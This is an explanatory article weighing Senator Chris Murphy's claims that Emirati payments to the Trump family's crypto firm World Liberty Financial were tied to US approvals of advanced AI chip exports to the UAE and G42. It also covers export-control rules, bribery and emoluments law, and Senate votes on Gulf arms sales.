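# Chris Murphy's case against the UAE chip approvals and the Trump family's crypto business

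## What did the UAE want, and how did the Trump family's stablecoin come into it?

In June 2025 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told the Senate that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had paid for a change in American policy. He said the UAE put $2 billion into the Trump family's new crypto business, and weeks later President Donald Trump agreed to let it have advanced AI chips that Washington had previously withheld. He called this corruption. The Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge* reproduces the debate, in which several Democratic colleagues joined him.

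The UAE, a small and wealthy Gulf monarchy, wants to become "the world leader in AI by 2031". To get close, it needs very large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many foreign buyers can get American ones only with a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls on them.

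### Why Washington restricted the chips

Before 2025, exporters already needed a BIS license to ship the best AI chips to the UAE. The formal reason was that the UAE was in BIS's country group D:4, a list that concerns missile technology. According to the law firm Covington, BIS applied its chip license requirement to the countries on that list, among others.

Officials feared diversion to China, meaning that someone in the UAE would pass the chips, or access to them, to a Chinese party not allowed to have them. This could happen without the chips leaving the country, because a Chinese company could train its models in an Emirati data center.

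Both parties voiced this fear. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company. On July 10 two Republican House committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, wrote about it to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In their letter, which the Congressional Record prints in full, they cited earlier warnings about G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the company's Chinese affiliations. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates kept up active ties with entities linked to China, including some working to evade American sanctions and export controls. They added that the UAE's president had just traveled to Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI there.

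Microsoft was to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42 in the first phase of the deal and export such technology to the UAE in the second. McCaul and Moolenaar did not ask Sullivan to stop the deal, but before the second phase went ahead, the chairmen wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese army, a briefing for their committees, and "significantly more robust national security guardrails".

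G42 says it cut its ties with China by the end of 2023, according to a digest of Wall Street Journal reporting on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Six months later, the chairmen still described the ties as current, but they were counting G42's affiliates as well as the company, so both accounts may be partly right. The Democratic senators Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts were also concerned. In a May 2025 letter, which Merkley's office published as *Merkley, Warren*, they wrote that American intelligence agencies had warned of G42's extensive ties to Chinese companies and the Chinese government.

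G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American officials had previously refused his requests for the chips because of concerns about China, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Trump's election gave him another chance, and he met Trump and his officials several times in the months that followed. At the White House in March 2025, he pressed for cooperation on AI.

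Tahnoon also chairs MGX, the Abu Dhabi state-backed investment fund that made the $2 billion payment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland told the Senate in June 2025 that the chairman of the fund that brought the family this business also chaired the company that stood to receive the chips. Tahnoon therefore had an interest in both transactions, whether or not he ever linked them.

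### How the $2 billion payment worked

World Liberty Financial, the crypto company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded in 2024, launched a stablecoin called USD1 in late March 2025. Steve Witkoff is Trump's Middle East envoy, and his son Zach co-founded the company. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, which for USD1 is one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar, hands out a token, and promises to return the dollar to whoever brings the token back. In the meantime, the issuer invests the dollar and keeps the interest. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that Treasury bills, cash and similar assets would back USD1, that a custodian called BitGo would manage the reserves, and that holders would receive no interest.

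That same month MGX made a minority investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, without disclosing which stablecoin it would pay in. On May 1, Zach Witkoff said it was USD1 while on a conference panel in Dubai with the president's son Eric, according to Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX’s $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025).

MGX gives World Liberty $2 billion for two billion USD1 tokens, then exchanges the tokens for its stake in Binance. The tokens pay Binance no interest. World Liberty holds the $2 billion as reserves, invests it, and collects the interest for as long as the tokens stay in circulation. When somebody redeems tokens for dollars, World Liberty pays out, destroys ("burns") the tokens and earns nothing more on that money.

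So the $2 billion bought a stake in Binance. It did not buy any part of World Liberty, and the Trump family could not simply pocket it, because World Liberty owed the same sum to whoever held the tokens. In effect World Liberty got an interest-free loan of $2 billion, repayable on demand. (Tahnoon did put money into the family's company by another route, a separate $500 million investment that Weiss (2026) described in Fortune, and in August 2026 The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) relayed a report of a further stake, in the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank.)

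What is such a loan worth? Safe dollar investments were yielding about 4% in the spring of 2025, and

$2,000,000,000 × 0.04 = $80,000,000 a year.

Merkley gave this figure in the Senate. *How the Trump family is poised to profit* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2025) had given it a month earlier, but as an upper bound, for good reasons. Binance might redeem the tokens quickly, to pay staff and suppliers or to hold something that earned interest. World Liberty might be keeping part of its reserves in cash that earned nothing. Binance might also have negotiated a cut, as it had with Circle, which issues a much larger stablecoin and agreed to pay Binance $60 million upfront plus a monthly fee.

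Later reporting answers most of this. Yaffe-Bellany (2026) found from the company's financial reports that World Liberty put most of its deposits into government money-market funds yielding about 4%. In a mid-2026 Bloomberg News analysis, published in the Daily Herald as *Trump family's stablecoin wealth fueled by Binance relationship*, a World Liberty spokesperson says the company shares revenue with no exchange. It does pay BitGo a fee, which Bloomberg estimates at roughly 0.3% of the reserves a year. Bloomberg assumed that reserves of $4.7 billion would yield 3.5%, or about $164 million. After subtracting about $14 million for BitGo and a small allowance for marketing, it estimated that World Liberty would keep about $147 million in 2026. On the same assumptions, $2 billion would earn $70 million, or $64 million after BitGo's fee. The senators' figure of $80 million is therefore somewhat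 high for 2026.

Marketing costs are the least certain part of that estimate. World Liberty gives Binance a promotions budget, and its spokesman told Yaffe-Bellany that the company, not Binance, paid for the incentives Binance offered to USD1 holders. These included a $40 million prize pool in January 2026. Some of the incentives came as WLFI, another token World Liberty issues, so their cash cost is hard to know.

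The tokens from the MGX deal seem to have stayed in circulation at least until the autumn of 2025. At about that time White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, estimated that they still made up about 70% of all USD1. She also estimated that World Liberty had already made around $35 million in interest from the deal, which is what $2 billion earns at 4% in a little over five months. If nobody redeemed the tokens before Trump's term ends in January 2029, the total interest at 4% would come to nearly $300 million.

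After that, the tokens cannot be traced. Binance later held 89% of the $5.4 billion of USD1 then in circulation, but, as DL News points out, an exchange does not necessarily own the tokens it holds, and one USD1 token is the same as any other. Binance may still have the two billion tokens from MGX, or it may have sold them to customers. A sale would not affect World Liberty's income, because the company earns interest on a token no matter who holds it. Only redemption would end that income, and the total supply had more than doubled since the deal.

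The Trump family owns only part of World Liberty, so only part of the interest is theirs. In June 2025, Van Hollen and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put the family's share at 60%. According to a later MEXC digest of Forbes reporting, a Trump family company owns 38% of USD1's issuer. Bloomberg's valuation fits the lower figure, crediting the family with $630 million, or 37%, of a stablecoin business worth roughly $1.7 billion. If World Liberty pays out profits in proportion to ownership, the family's share of the $80 million would be about $30 million a year at 38%, or $48 million at 60%.

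Besides interest, the deal gave World Liberty a much larger stablecoin. The supply of USD1 grew from less than $130 million on April 27, 2025 to more than $2.1 billion by early May, according to The Block's *Trump-tied World Liberty Financial’s USD1 stablecoin market cap surges* (2025). Within weeks of its launch, USD1 had become the seventh-largest stablecoin, almost entirely through one customer. Schwartz and Weiss expected the deal to raise USD1's profile and make it easier to trade, even if World Liberty had to give away most of the interest.

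### The chip decisions, beside the crypto dates

| Date | Chips | MGX and USD1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from May 15 | |
| March 2025 | Tahnoon visits the White House | MGX invests in Binance; World Liberty launches USD1 |
| May 1, 2025 | | Zach Witkoff names USD1 as the means of payment |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | |
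| May 15, 2025 | The US and the UAE agree a framework on AI | |
| Late 2025 | First licenses | |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS upgrades the UAE and frees some buyers from licensing | BIS promises MGX favorable review |

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it.

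BIS went back to its position before January 2025, when it had required licenses for countries in group D:4, which still included the UAE. An exporter therefore needed a license to ship advanced chips to Abu Dhabi on both May 12 and May 14, 2025. Sanders later told the Senate that this move lifted the restrictions on chips for the UAE, which overstates it. The larger change that month was that the administration now said it was willing to approve such sales.

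It said so two days later, in a framework agreement with the UAE. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the plan was for a cluster of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that would start with a 1-gigawatt site and eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Wall Street Journal reported a commitment of around 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. Longport's *After the UAE's $2 billion investment*, a digest of media reports, describes this as a rise from about 100,000 a year, with one-fifth going to G42. G42's share would then be about 100,000 chips a year, equal to the entire earlier figure.

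The framework came exactly two weeks after the naming of USD1. But the chip question predated both. Tahnoon had been lobbying for months, and Merkley and Warren wrote in their letter, before the framework existed, that Trump would decide on chips for the UAE "in the coming weeks".

The first licenses followed in late 2025. As part of their early authorizations, some Emirati companies had to build compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. Morgan Lewis expects Washington to hold other firms in the region to similar standards.

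Then, on July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from two restrictive country groups, D:3 and D:4, to Country Group A:5 through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, A:5 members get the regulations' most favorable treatment for license exceptions, which let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a license each time. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cited the military partnership between the two countries and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion.

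Chips got separate treatment. Once the UAE left D:4, BIS would ordinarily have stopped requiring licenses for them, so the agency wrote into the rule that it would go on doing so. For the most advanced chips it relies on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which, as Covington notes, nobody had ever formally repealed. A shipment escapes the requirement only if the final recipient and every end user in the UAE appear on a new list of approved entities. The list has room for three kinds of buyer:

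- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, the only two Emirati companies on it
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

G42 and Core42 may receive advanced chips without a license until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. Their approval then lapses unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the rule's preamble, the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS does not define what becoming a US company means. An Emirati company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

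For G42, the company that worried McCaul and Moolenaar in 2024, this removes the ordinary license review before each shipment. BIS still keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and an exporter still needs a license if the chips are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It also needs one if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the chips to train models for a Chinese party for military-intelligence purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. But that training control depends on the exporter's knowledge, and a seller in California may know little about who rents computing time in Abu Dhabi.

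Unlike G42, MGX is not an approved entity, as the law firm Steptoe states. State backing alone does not make it one, because the approval of government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. BIS wrote in the preamble, not in the regulation itself, that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for the export of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. Those shipments still need a license unless another authorization covers them.

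## What did Murphy allege, and does the evidence support it?

Murphy made his case in two Senate speeches in June 2025 and another in February 2026, by which time his argument had changed a good deal.

Murphy gave the first speech on a Monday in early June. According to his office's transcript, he told the Senate that Trump had asked Qatar for a $400 million jet and was pressing the UAE for "a $2 billion gift" at the same time. The Emiratis could have used any stablecoin. Murphy said they picked a new one to put money in Trump's pocket, and in return they wanted him to lift the restrictions on chips. Zach Witkoff's role added to the appeal, because one deal would enrich both the president's family and that of his Middle East envoy.

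Murphy went further on June 11, shortly before the Senate voted on an arms sale to the UAE. According to the Congressional Record, he said that Trump had sent his son Eric and Zach Witkoff to the UAE to request the $2 billion, and that the UAE "felt like it had to comply". He compared the money to the tribute kings once demanded. In this version, Trump's request was close to extortion, and the UAE paid because it needed American weapons and chips.

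By February 2026, the Wall Street Journal had just reported that investors tied to Sheikh Tahnoon secretly bought 49% of World Liberty four days before Trump's inauguration. In a speech that followed, also published by his Senate office, Murphy portrayed the UAE as a willing buyer. "Those are the elements of a bribe," he said of the payments and the chip approvals that came after them. He still considered the MGX deal corrupt, but called it "a little bit more oblique" because MGX had used Trump's stablecoin to finance an investment in another company.

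In June Murphy complained that Trump was acting "publicly, brazenly, out in the open". In February Murphy said it was no wonder the two sides had kept their deal secret. Neither point proves much, since companies announce some investments and keep others private for many reasons.

### The claims of June 2025

Murphy named no witness or document showing that Trump asked for the money. He inferred the request from the Trump sons' trip to the UAE. But MGX had made its Binance investment in March, weeks before Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff appeared together in Dubai. They may have asked MGX to pay in USD1, MGX may have offered, or Binance may have proposed it. Some reports said that Binance had pushed for USD1, but its chief executive, Richard Teng, called those reports "totally false" in a broadcast carried by PBA.

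Binance had its own reason to please Trump. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a June 2026 staff report by the Senate Banking Democrats, also cites press reports that Binance wrote the basic code behind USD1. If Binance chose the stablecoin to help its founder, the choice was unrelated to the chip approvals. Murphy's claim that the president personally requested the $2 billion remains unproven.

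Murphy's claim that the deal put "$2 billion into the Trump family's pockets" is wrong, because World Liberty gained only the interest on that money. At $80 million a year, it would need 25 years to earn $2 billion. Van Hollen, who spoke right after Murphy on June 11, correctly said the family stood to make tens of millions of dollars a year.

Murphy also overstated how far the chip policy had changed. In June he said that neither the first Trump administration nor Biden's had let the UAE have the technology, and in February that "we've never sold these chips to UAE". But exports required a license and were not banned, and Microsoft says it obtained licenses from the Biden administration for advanced chips in its own Emirati data centers. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE's purchases without ending them. The Senate Banking Democrats themselves write that scrapping the rule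 let the country have three or four times as many chips as before, which implies it was already getting some.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. Trump broke with earlier policy on how many chips the UAE could have and on whether G42 could be trusted with them. Biden's officials had turned down Tahnoon's requests, and American intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. In November 2025 the Commerce Department nevertheless authorized G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

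Finally, Murphy said that Steve Witkoff "marched over to UAE" just before the president's visit and announced that the restrictions would end. But the framework agreement came out of Trump's visit, and the Senate Banking Democrats, who had good reason to mention Witkoff, write only that "the U.S." announced it. According to later reporting, Witkoff did play a part in the decision, but not the one Murphy described.

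### What reporters found

Eric Lipton, David Yaffe-Bellany and three colleagues published an investigation of the two deals in the New York Times in September 2025. They reviewed correspondence and interviewed more than 75 people, many of them anonymously, according to World Trade Scanner's *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*, which reprints the article. They found that the chip and crypto agreements were intertwined and that even some of Trump's staff worried about conflicts of interest, but they found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

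The Times reported that Witkoff had argued for giving the UAE access to the chips while his family was doing business with Tahnoon, according to a summary in Business Standard (2025). A person close to Witkoff later disputed this, telling reporters that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "negotiations" means only the talks with the Emiratis, not arguments inside the White House.

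The main obstacle to the chip deal was David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, according to Raw Story's *Exposed*, another summary of the investigation. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, helped get Feith fired but says the reason was unrelated to the chip deal. In February, Murphy cited Feith's objections as a sign that Trump had ignored his own experts. The objections show that the decision was contested on security grounds, but not why Feith's side lost.

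The Wall Street Journal's report of January 31, 2026 strengthened Murphy's case much more. It described a contract, signed by Eric Trump, under which Tahnoon's representatives would pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. The buyers would pay half up front, "steering $187 million to Trump family entities", according to the Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *‘Spy Sheikh’ Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that at least $31 million was to go to entities linked to the Witkoff family. World Liberty confirmed that the transaction took place.

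The numbers fit together. The $187 million is about 75% of the first $250 million. If the sellers divided the money in proportion to what they owned, the Trump family held about 75% of World Liberty before the sale. Selling 49% of that holding would leave it with

0.75 × 0.51 ≈ 0.38,

or 38%, which is the share that Forbes later reported.

The family could keep this payment, unlike the one from MGX. Murphy told the Senate that Trump reportedly owned 70% of the family company involved, with his sons believed to hold the rest. If the $187 million was split in proportion to ownership, Trump's share was about $130 million.

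The sale also tied World Liberty to G42, the company that wanted the chips. Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that both men who signed for Tahnoon held top positions at G42. The Senate Banking Democrats add that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the investment. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

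The staff report also traces how the sale came about. After Trump named Steve Witkoff as his envoy in November 2024, Witkoff attended a crypto conference in the UAE and met Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. Weeks later, Aryam bought the stake. This sequence suggests that Witkoff may have discussed the investment with Tahnoon, but it doesn't show that they discussed chips.

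The $500 million price valued the whole company at about $1 billion, when World Liberty had no stablecoin and had sold little besides a token of its own. The Senate Banking Democrats call the terms "uniquely favorable to the Trump family". But Bloomberg's 2026 valuation of the stablecoin business, roughly $1.7 billion, would make a 49% share worth more than $800 million. That is a paper gain for the buyers, although much of the growth came from Tahnoon's other fund, MGX.

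MGX may also have had a commercial reason for its choice of stablecoin. In June 2025 Murphy asked why the Emiratis would pick a small, untested company unless they wanted to enrich Trump. One possible answer is that Tahnoon and his fellow investors already owned nearly half of it. If their stake carries a matching share of the profits, about $39 million of every $80 million in interest belongs to them. The stake makes the MGX payment look less like a gift to the Trumps, but it also means that when Trump's officials were deciding whether Tahnoon's company could have the chips, Tahnoon was the Trump family's business partner.

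### Ten favors to the UAE?

The Senate Banking Democrats list ten developments since the inauguration that they say benefited the UAE. Three concern chips: the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the May 2025 framework, and the November authorization for G42. The list also includes a $1.4 billion arms sale and two decisions on foreign investment. The Treasury Department created a fast track for foreign investors, which the UAE had lobbied for, and a Treasury-led committee approved G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chipmaker.

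The other four are weaker. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance, and Trump pardoned Zhao. Both helped a crypto company headquartered in the UAE, which isn't quite the same as helping the UAE. MGX acquired 15% of TikTok's American business in a sale by TikTok's Chinese owner that needed the US government's approval. G42 announced a role in a State Department program for securing the AI supply chain.

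This is a partisan document, written by the staff of senators who had already accused Trump of corruption. The staff describe their findings as raising "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, which is more careful than Murphy's language. More seriously, they counted only decisions that favored the UAE and didn't compare its treatment with that of other countries. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule lifted the caps for every country that had them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, as for G42. If Saudi Arabia got the same terms without a payment to World Liberty, such a payment can't be the whole explanation for the UAE's approvals.

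A later decision is harder to explain away because it benefited both the Trump family and Tahnoon. In the summer of 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator in Trump's administration that charters national banks, gave preliminary approval to World Liberty's planned trust bank. A few weeks later, The Block relayed a report that Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% of the bank's holding company.

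### The replies

Trump denies knowing about the $500 million Abu Dhabi crypto stake. "I don't know about it," he told reporters on February 2, 2026, two days after the Journal's story, adding that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). He said much the same to Ross Douthat on *60 Minutes* on November 8, in an interview whose transcript CBS News published. Trump agreed that he co-owned World Liberty, and Douthat asked how this differed from what Trump would have called corrupt in the Biden family. "I know nothing about it," he replied, according to Raw Story's *Trump cornered on '60 Minutes' over family business interests* (2026). Asked why he had not divested, he answered, "How do you divest from cash?"

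If he is telling the truth about early 2025, the bribery allegation against him mostly fails for that period, because he could not have sold a decision for a payment he didn't know about. But his denial cannot cover July 2026, when BIS gave the UAE its new status and freed G42 from ordinary licensing, because reporters had already asked him about the stake in person by then.

World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said any link between the investment and the chips was "100% false". He said the company made the deal because it was good for business, and that holding a private American company to a special standard when it raised money would be "ridiculous and un-American". He also said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had any role in the sale or involvement in the company since taking office. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*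 (2026) also quotes the White House counsel, David Warrington, who said Trump had "no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities" and that Witkoff did not take part in official matters that could affect his own finances.

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. The trust keeps Trump out of daily management, but it doesn't stop him from knowing what he owns, as his answer to Douthat shows, or from benefiting when the company does well. The White House and World Liberty were still denying any conflict in late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

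The administration also has policy reasons for the chip decisions. Besides the UAE's promises on diversion, the Bureau of Industry and Security in July 2026 cited the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran that began that February. The UAE has also promised to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centers. Officials such as David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued that if Washington refused to sell, Gulf countries would build on Chinese technology instead.

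These are serious reasons, and a president with no money at stake could have found them persuasive. The support in the Iran war came too late to explain decisions made in 2025. The defense partnership, a status Biden granted in 2024, and the worry about Chinese competition can both help explain them. But neither fully resolves the concern about G42, because the UAE's promises to keep chips and computing power from leaking to China are reliable only to the extent that Washington can check them.

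### What the law would require

Federal bribery law makes it a crime for a public official to corruptly seek or accept anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The money can go to someone else, so a prosecutor would not need to show that Trump received it personally. Approving chip exports would easily qualify as an official act, which the Supreme Court has held must be a formal exercise of government power, not merely arranging a meeting.

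Murphy was right that there was a payment and an official act that helped the man behind it, which are both elements of a bribe. To establish the missing element, a prosecutor would have to prove that Trump took the money, or agreed to let others take it, in return for the decision on chips. A jury could infer this from circumstances, even if the parties never wrote it down or said it outright. But the circumstances here have other possible explanations. Tahnoon was already seeking chips before the investment, and he had a commercial interest in crypto. Emirati investors might have bought the stake in the hope of general goodwill, which would be troubling but would not be bribery without an agreement about official action. Executives who work for both G42 and World Liberty had the opportunity to pass on an offer, and evidence that one of them did so would strengthen the case for bribery.

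*Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, made prosecuting a president even harder. The Court said that prosecutors in a bribery case may use the public record to show that the president performed an official act, along with evidence of what he received or demanded for it. But they may not use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers that probe the act itself. This could exclude some of the most useful evidence, such as what Feith and his colleagues heard about why Trump approved the chips.

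The legal test for Witkoff is simpler because prosecutors would not have to prove an exchange. A criminal conflict-of-interest law bars executive branch employees, including envoys but not the president, from taking a substantial part in official matters that affect their own financial interests. Whether Witkoff broke it would depend on what he still owned, whether the chip decision affected the value of those holdings, and whether he argued for the chips, as the Times reported, or only received briefings. Senators later tried to establish what he still owned.

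The foreign emoluments clause doesn't require an exchange either. It bars anyone holding a federal office of profit or trust from accepting a "present" or "emolument" of any kind from a foreign state without Congress's consent. Donald Sherman, president of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, called the Emirati stake a "possible violation" of the clause, according to The Daily Beast's *Eric Trump Flinches at Being Cornered on Crypto Grift*.

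"Possible" is the right word because a legal claim over either crypto deal would face difficulties. MGX is an arm of a foreign state, or close to one, but it paid a dollar for each one-dollar token, and Trump benefited only indirectly, through interest. Aryam's payment went straight to the Trump family's companies, but Aryam belongs to Tahnoon's circle, and Trump's lawyers could say that Tahnoon was investing as a private businessman. They could also say that Trump held no office when Eric signed the contract, though that argument would be weaker for any installments and profits that arrived after the inauguration.

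Courts have never settled whether an ordinary business payment counts as an emolument. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department argued that it did not, but two federal trial judges rejected that argument. Higher courts then ended the cases without deciding the question.

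## Why did Murphy try to block arms sales, and how did the Senate vote?

Murphy opposed the chip approvals. As a senator in the minority, he could not force a Senate vote on them, but he could force votes on arms sales. The administration was proposing three sales to the UAE in the week of the chip agreement.

### Why arms and not chips

The Arms Export Control Act gives Congress a chance to reject large arms sales before they go through. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research agency, describes the procedure for sales between governments, which fall under section 36(b) of the act:

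1. The administration formally notifies Congress. For the UAE and Qatar it must do so 30 days before making the buyer a formal offer, if the sale includes at least $14 million of major defense equipment or $50 million of other defense goods or services.
2. A senator introduces a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the Foreign Relations Committee.
3. If the committee has not reported on it within 10 days, any senator who supports it can make a motion to discharge, which would take it out of the committee's hands. This motion is privileged, so the majority leader cannot simply keep it off the floor. Senators debate it for at most an hour and decide it by simple majority.
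4. If the motion passes, the Senate can take up the resolution itself, debate it for up to 10 hours and vote.
5. The House must pass it too. The act gives House members no equivalent way to discharge it, so the majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee can leave it there.
6. The president can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

The president can also declare an emergency and skip the 30-day wait.

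The Commerce Department handles chip exports under separate rules. The arms review covers some goods on Commerce's control list, mainly major defense equipment in the "600 series", but advanced AI chips are not in that series. The department could therefore authorize 35,000 chips for G42 without any senator being able to use the arms review to force a vote. Congress can still pass an ordinary law against chip exports, but a bill's sponsor usually needs the majority's help to get it to the floor, and Republicans had the majority in 2025.

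Even for arms, the procedure had never blocked a sale by December 2024, although members of Congress had introduced 127 joint resolutions of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2024). In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

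Opponents of a sale did better in 1986, when the Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 against sending missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, but he had already agreed to take the Stinger missiles out of the sale. So a failed resolution can still change a sale if enough of the president's own party votes for it.

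### The four resolutions

Murphy filed four resolutions on May 15, 2025, the day of the framework agreement on AI. Trump also announced $200 billion in new deals with the UAE that day, according to Reuters' *Democrats look to block UAE arms sales, as Trump announces new deals*. Van Hollen, Sanders and Tim Kaine of Virginia co-sponsored all four resolutions, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii joined on the two largest. The values below come from Jewish Insider's *Sen. Murphy to force votes on halting weapons sales*.

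| Resolution | Buyer | Main contents of the sale | Value | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.J. Res. 51 | UAE | Parts and support for F-16 fighters | $130 million | None |
| S.J. Res. 52 | UAE | Spare parts for Apache, Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters | $150 million | None |
| S.J. Res. 53 | Qatar | Eight MQ-9B armed drones, with bombs and missiles | $1.9 billion | June 11, 2025 |
| S.J. Res. 54 | UAE | Six Chinook transport helicopters | $1.32 billion | June 11, 2025 |

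The Qatar resolution was a response to Qatar's offer of a $400 million Boeing 747 for use as Air Force One. Murphy said he would move to block the drones unless Qatar withdrew the offer or Trump turned it down. Trump said the jet was a gift to the United States and not to him, according to Axios' *GOP protects billions in weapons sales from Democratic retaliation* (2025).

Murphy disputed this on the Senate floor on June 11, after speaking to the defense secretary that morning. He said the refit would take several years and cost more than $1 billion, and that the jet would be ready at about the same time as two new Air Force Ones already on order from Boeing. Trump would then take it when he left office, supposedly for his presidential library. If Murphy was right about the timing, the government would pay for the refit and get little use out of the plane.

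Murphy's argument about the drones was weaker. The first Trump administration had proposed selling armed MQ-9B drones to the UAE in 2020, and the Senate had declined to block that sale. Yet Murphy told the Senate that the United States had never before been willing to send its most sensitive drone technology into the Middle East.

The sponsors of the UAE resolutions also had a reason unrelated to crypto. They accused the UAE of arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting Sudan's army since 2023. In January 2025, the US government determined that the RSF had committed genocide. Van Hollen told the Senate that President Biden thought he had assurances from Emirati leaders that the weapons would stop. At the end of Biden's term, Van Hollen asked for a briefing and learned that the government believed the UAE was still sending them.

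The UAE denies arming the RSF, though Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described it as claiming to have ended its support. In a statement published by the committee's Democrats, he said credible reports and investigations, some of them inside the US government, indicated otherwise.

Meeks had already placed a "hold" on major arms sales to any country sustaining the war in Sudan. By custom, the State Department shows large sales to the foreign affairs committees before it sends the formal notice, and it generally waits if a member places a hold on one. *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls these holds "one of the few practical instruments" available. In May the administration told Meeks it would send the UAE notices anyway, which left opponents of the sales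 with disapproval resolutions.

Sudan was at least as important to Van Hollen as the crypto deal. In his office's *Van Hollen, Murphy, Sanders, Kaine, Schatz File Joint Resolutions of Disapproval*, he said the UAE should get no American weapons until it stopped arming the RSF. A senator could accept that argument without believing that anyone had bought a chip decision. Murphy made little use of it. He never mentioned Sudan in his speech before the vote, and Van Hollen and Sanders made the case instead.

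### The debate

On June 10 the White House announced its opposition to the UAE resolution. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy S.J. Res. 54* (2025), Trump's advisers would recommend a veto if it reached him. The White House expected the Chinooks to be used for search and rescue, disaster relief, humanitarian support and counterterrorism. It also argued that such sales kept Gulf countries from buying from America's adversaries, much as Sacks argued about chips.

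"I admit that these are imperfect vehicles," Murphy told the Senate the next day, according to the Congressional Record. He called both countries important partners and said the United States could not have rescued thousands of people from Afghanistan without Qatar's help. He said he wanted to stop "business as usual" while the two governments were willing to pay Trump tribute, not to end the military relationships permanently.

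The resolutions contained no such condition. The Chinook resolution, the U.S. Senate's *Providing for congressional disapproval of the proposed foreign military sale*, would have prohibited that sale. It would have amounted to a pause only because the same or a later administration could propose selling the helicopters again.

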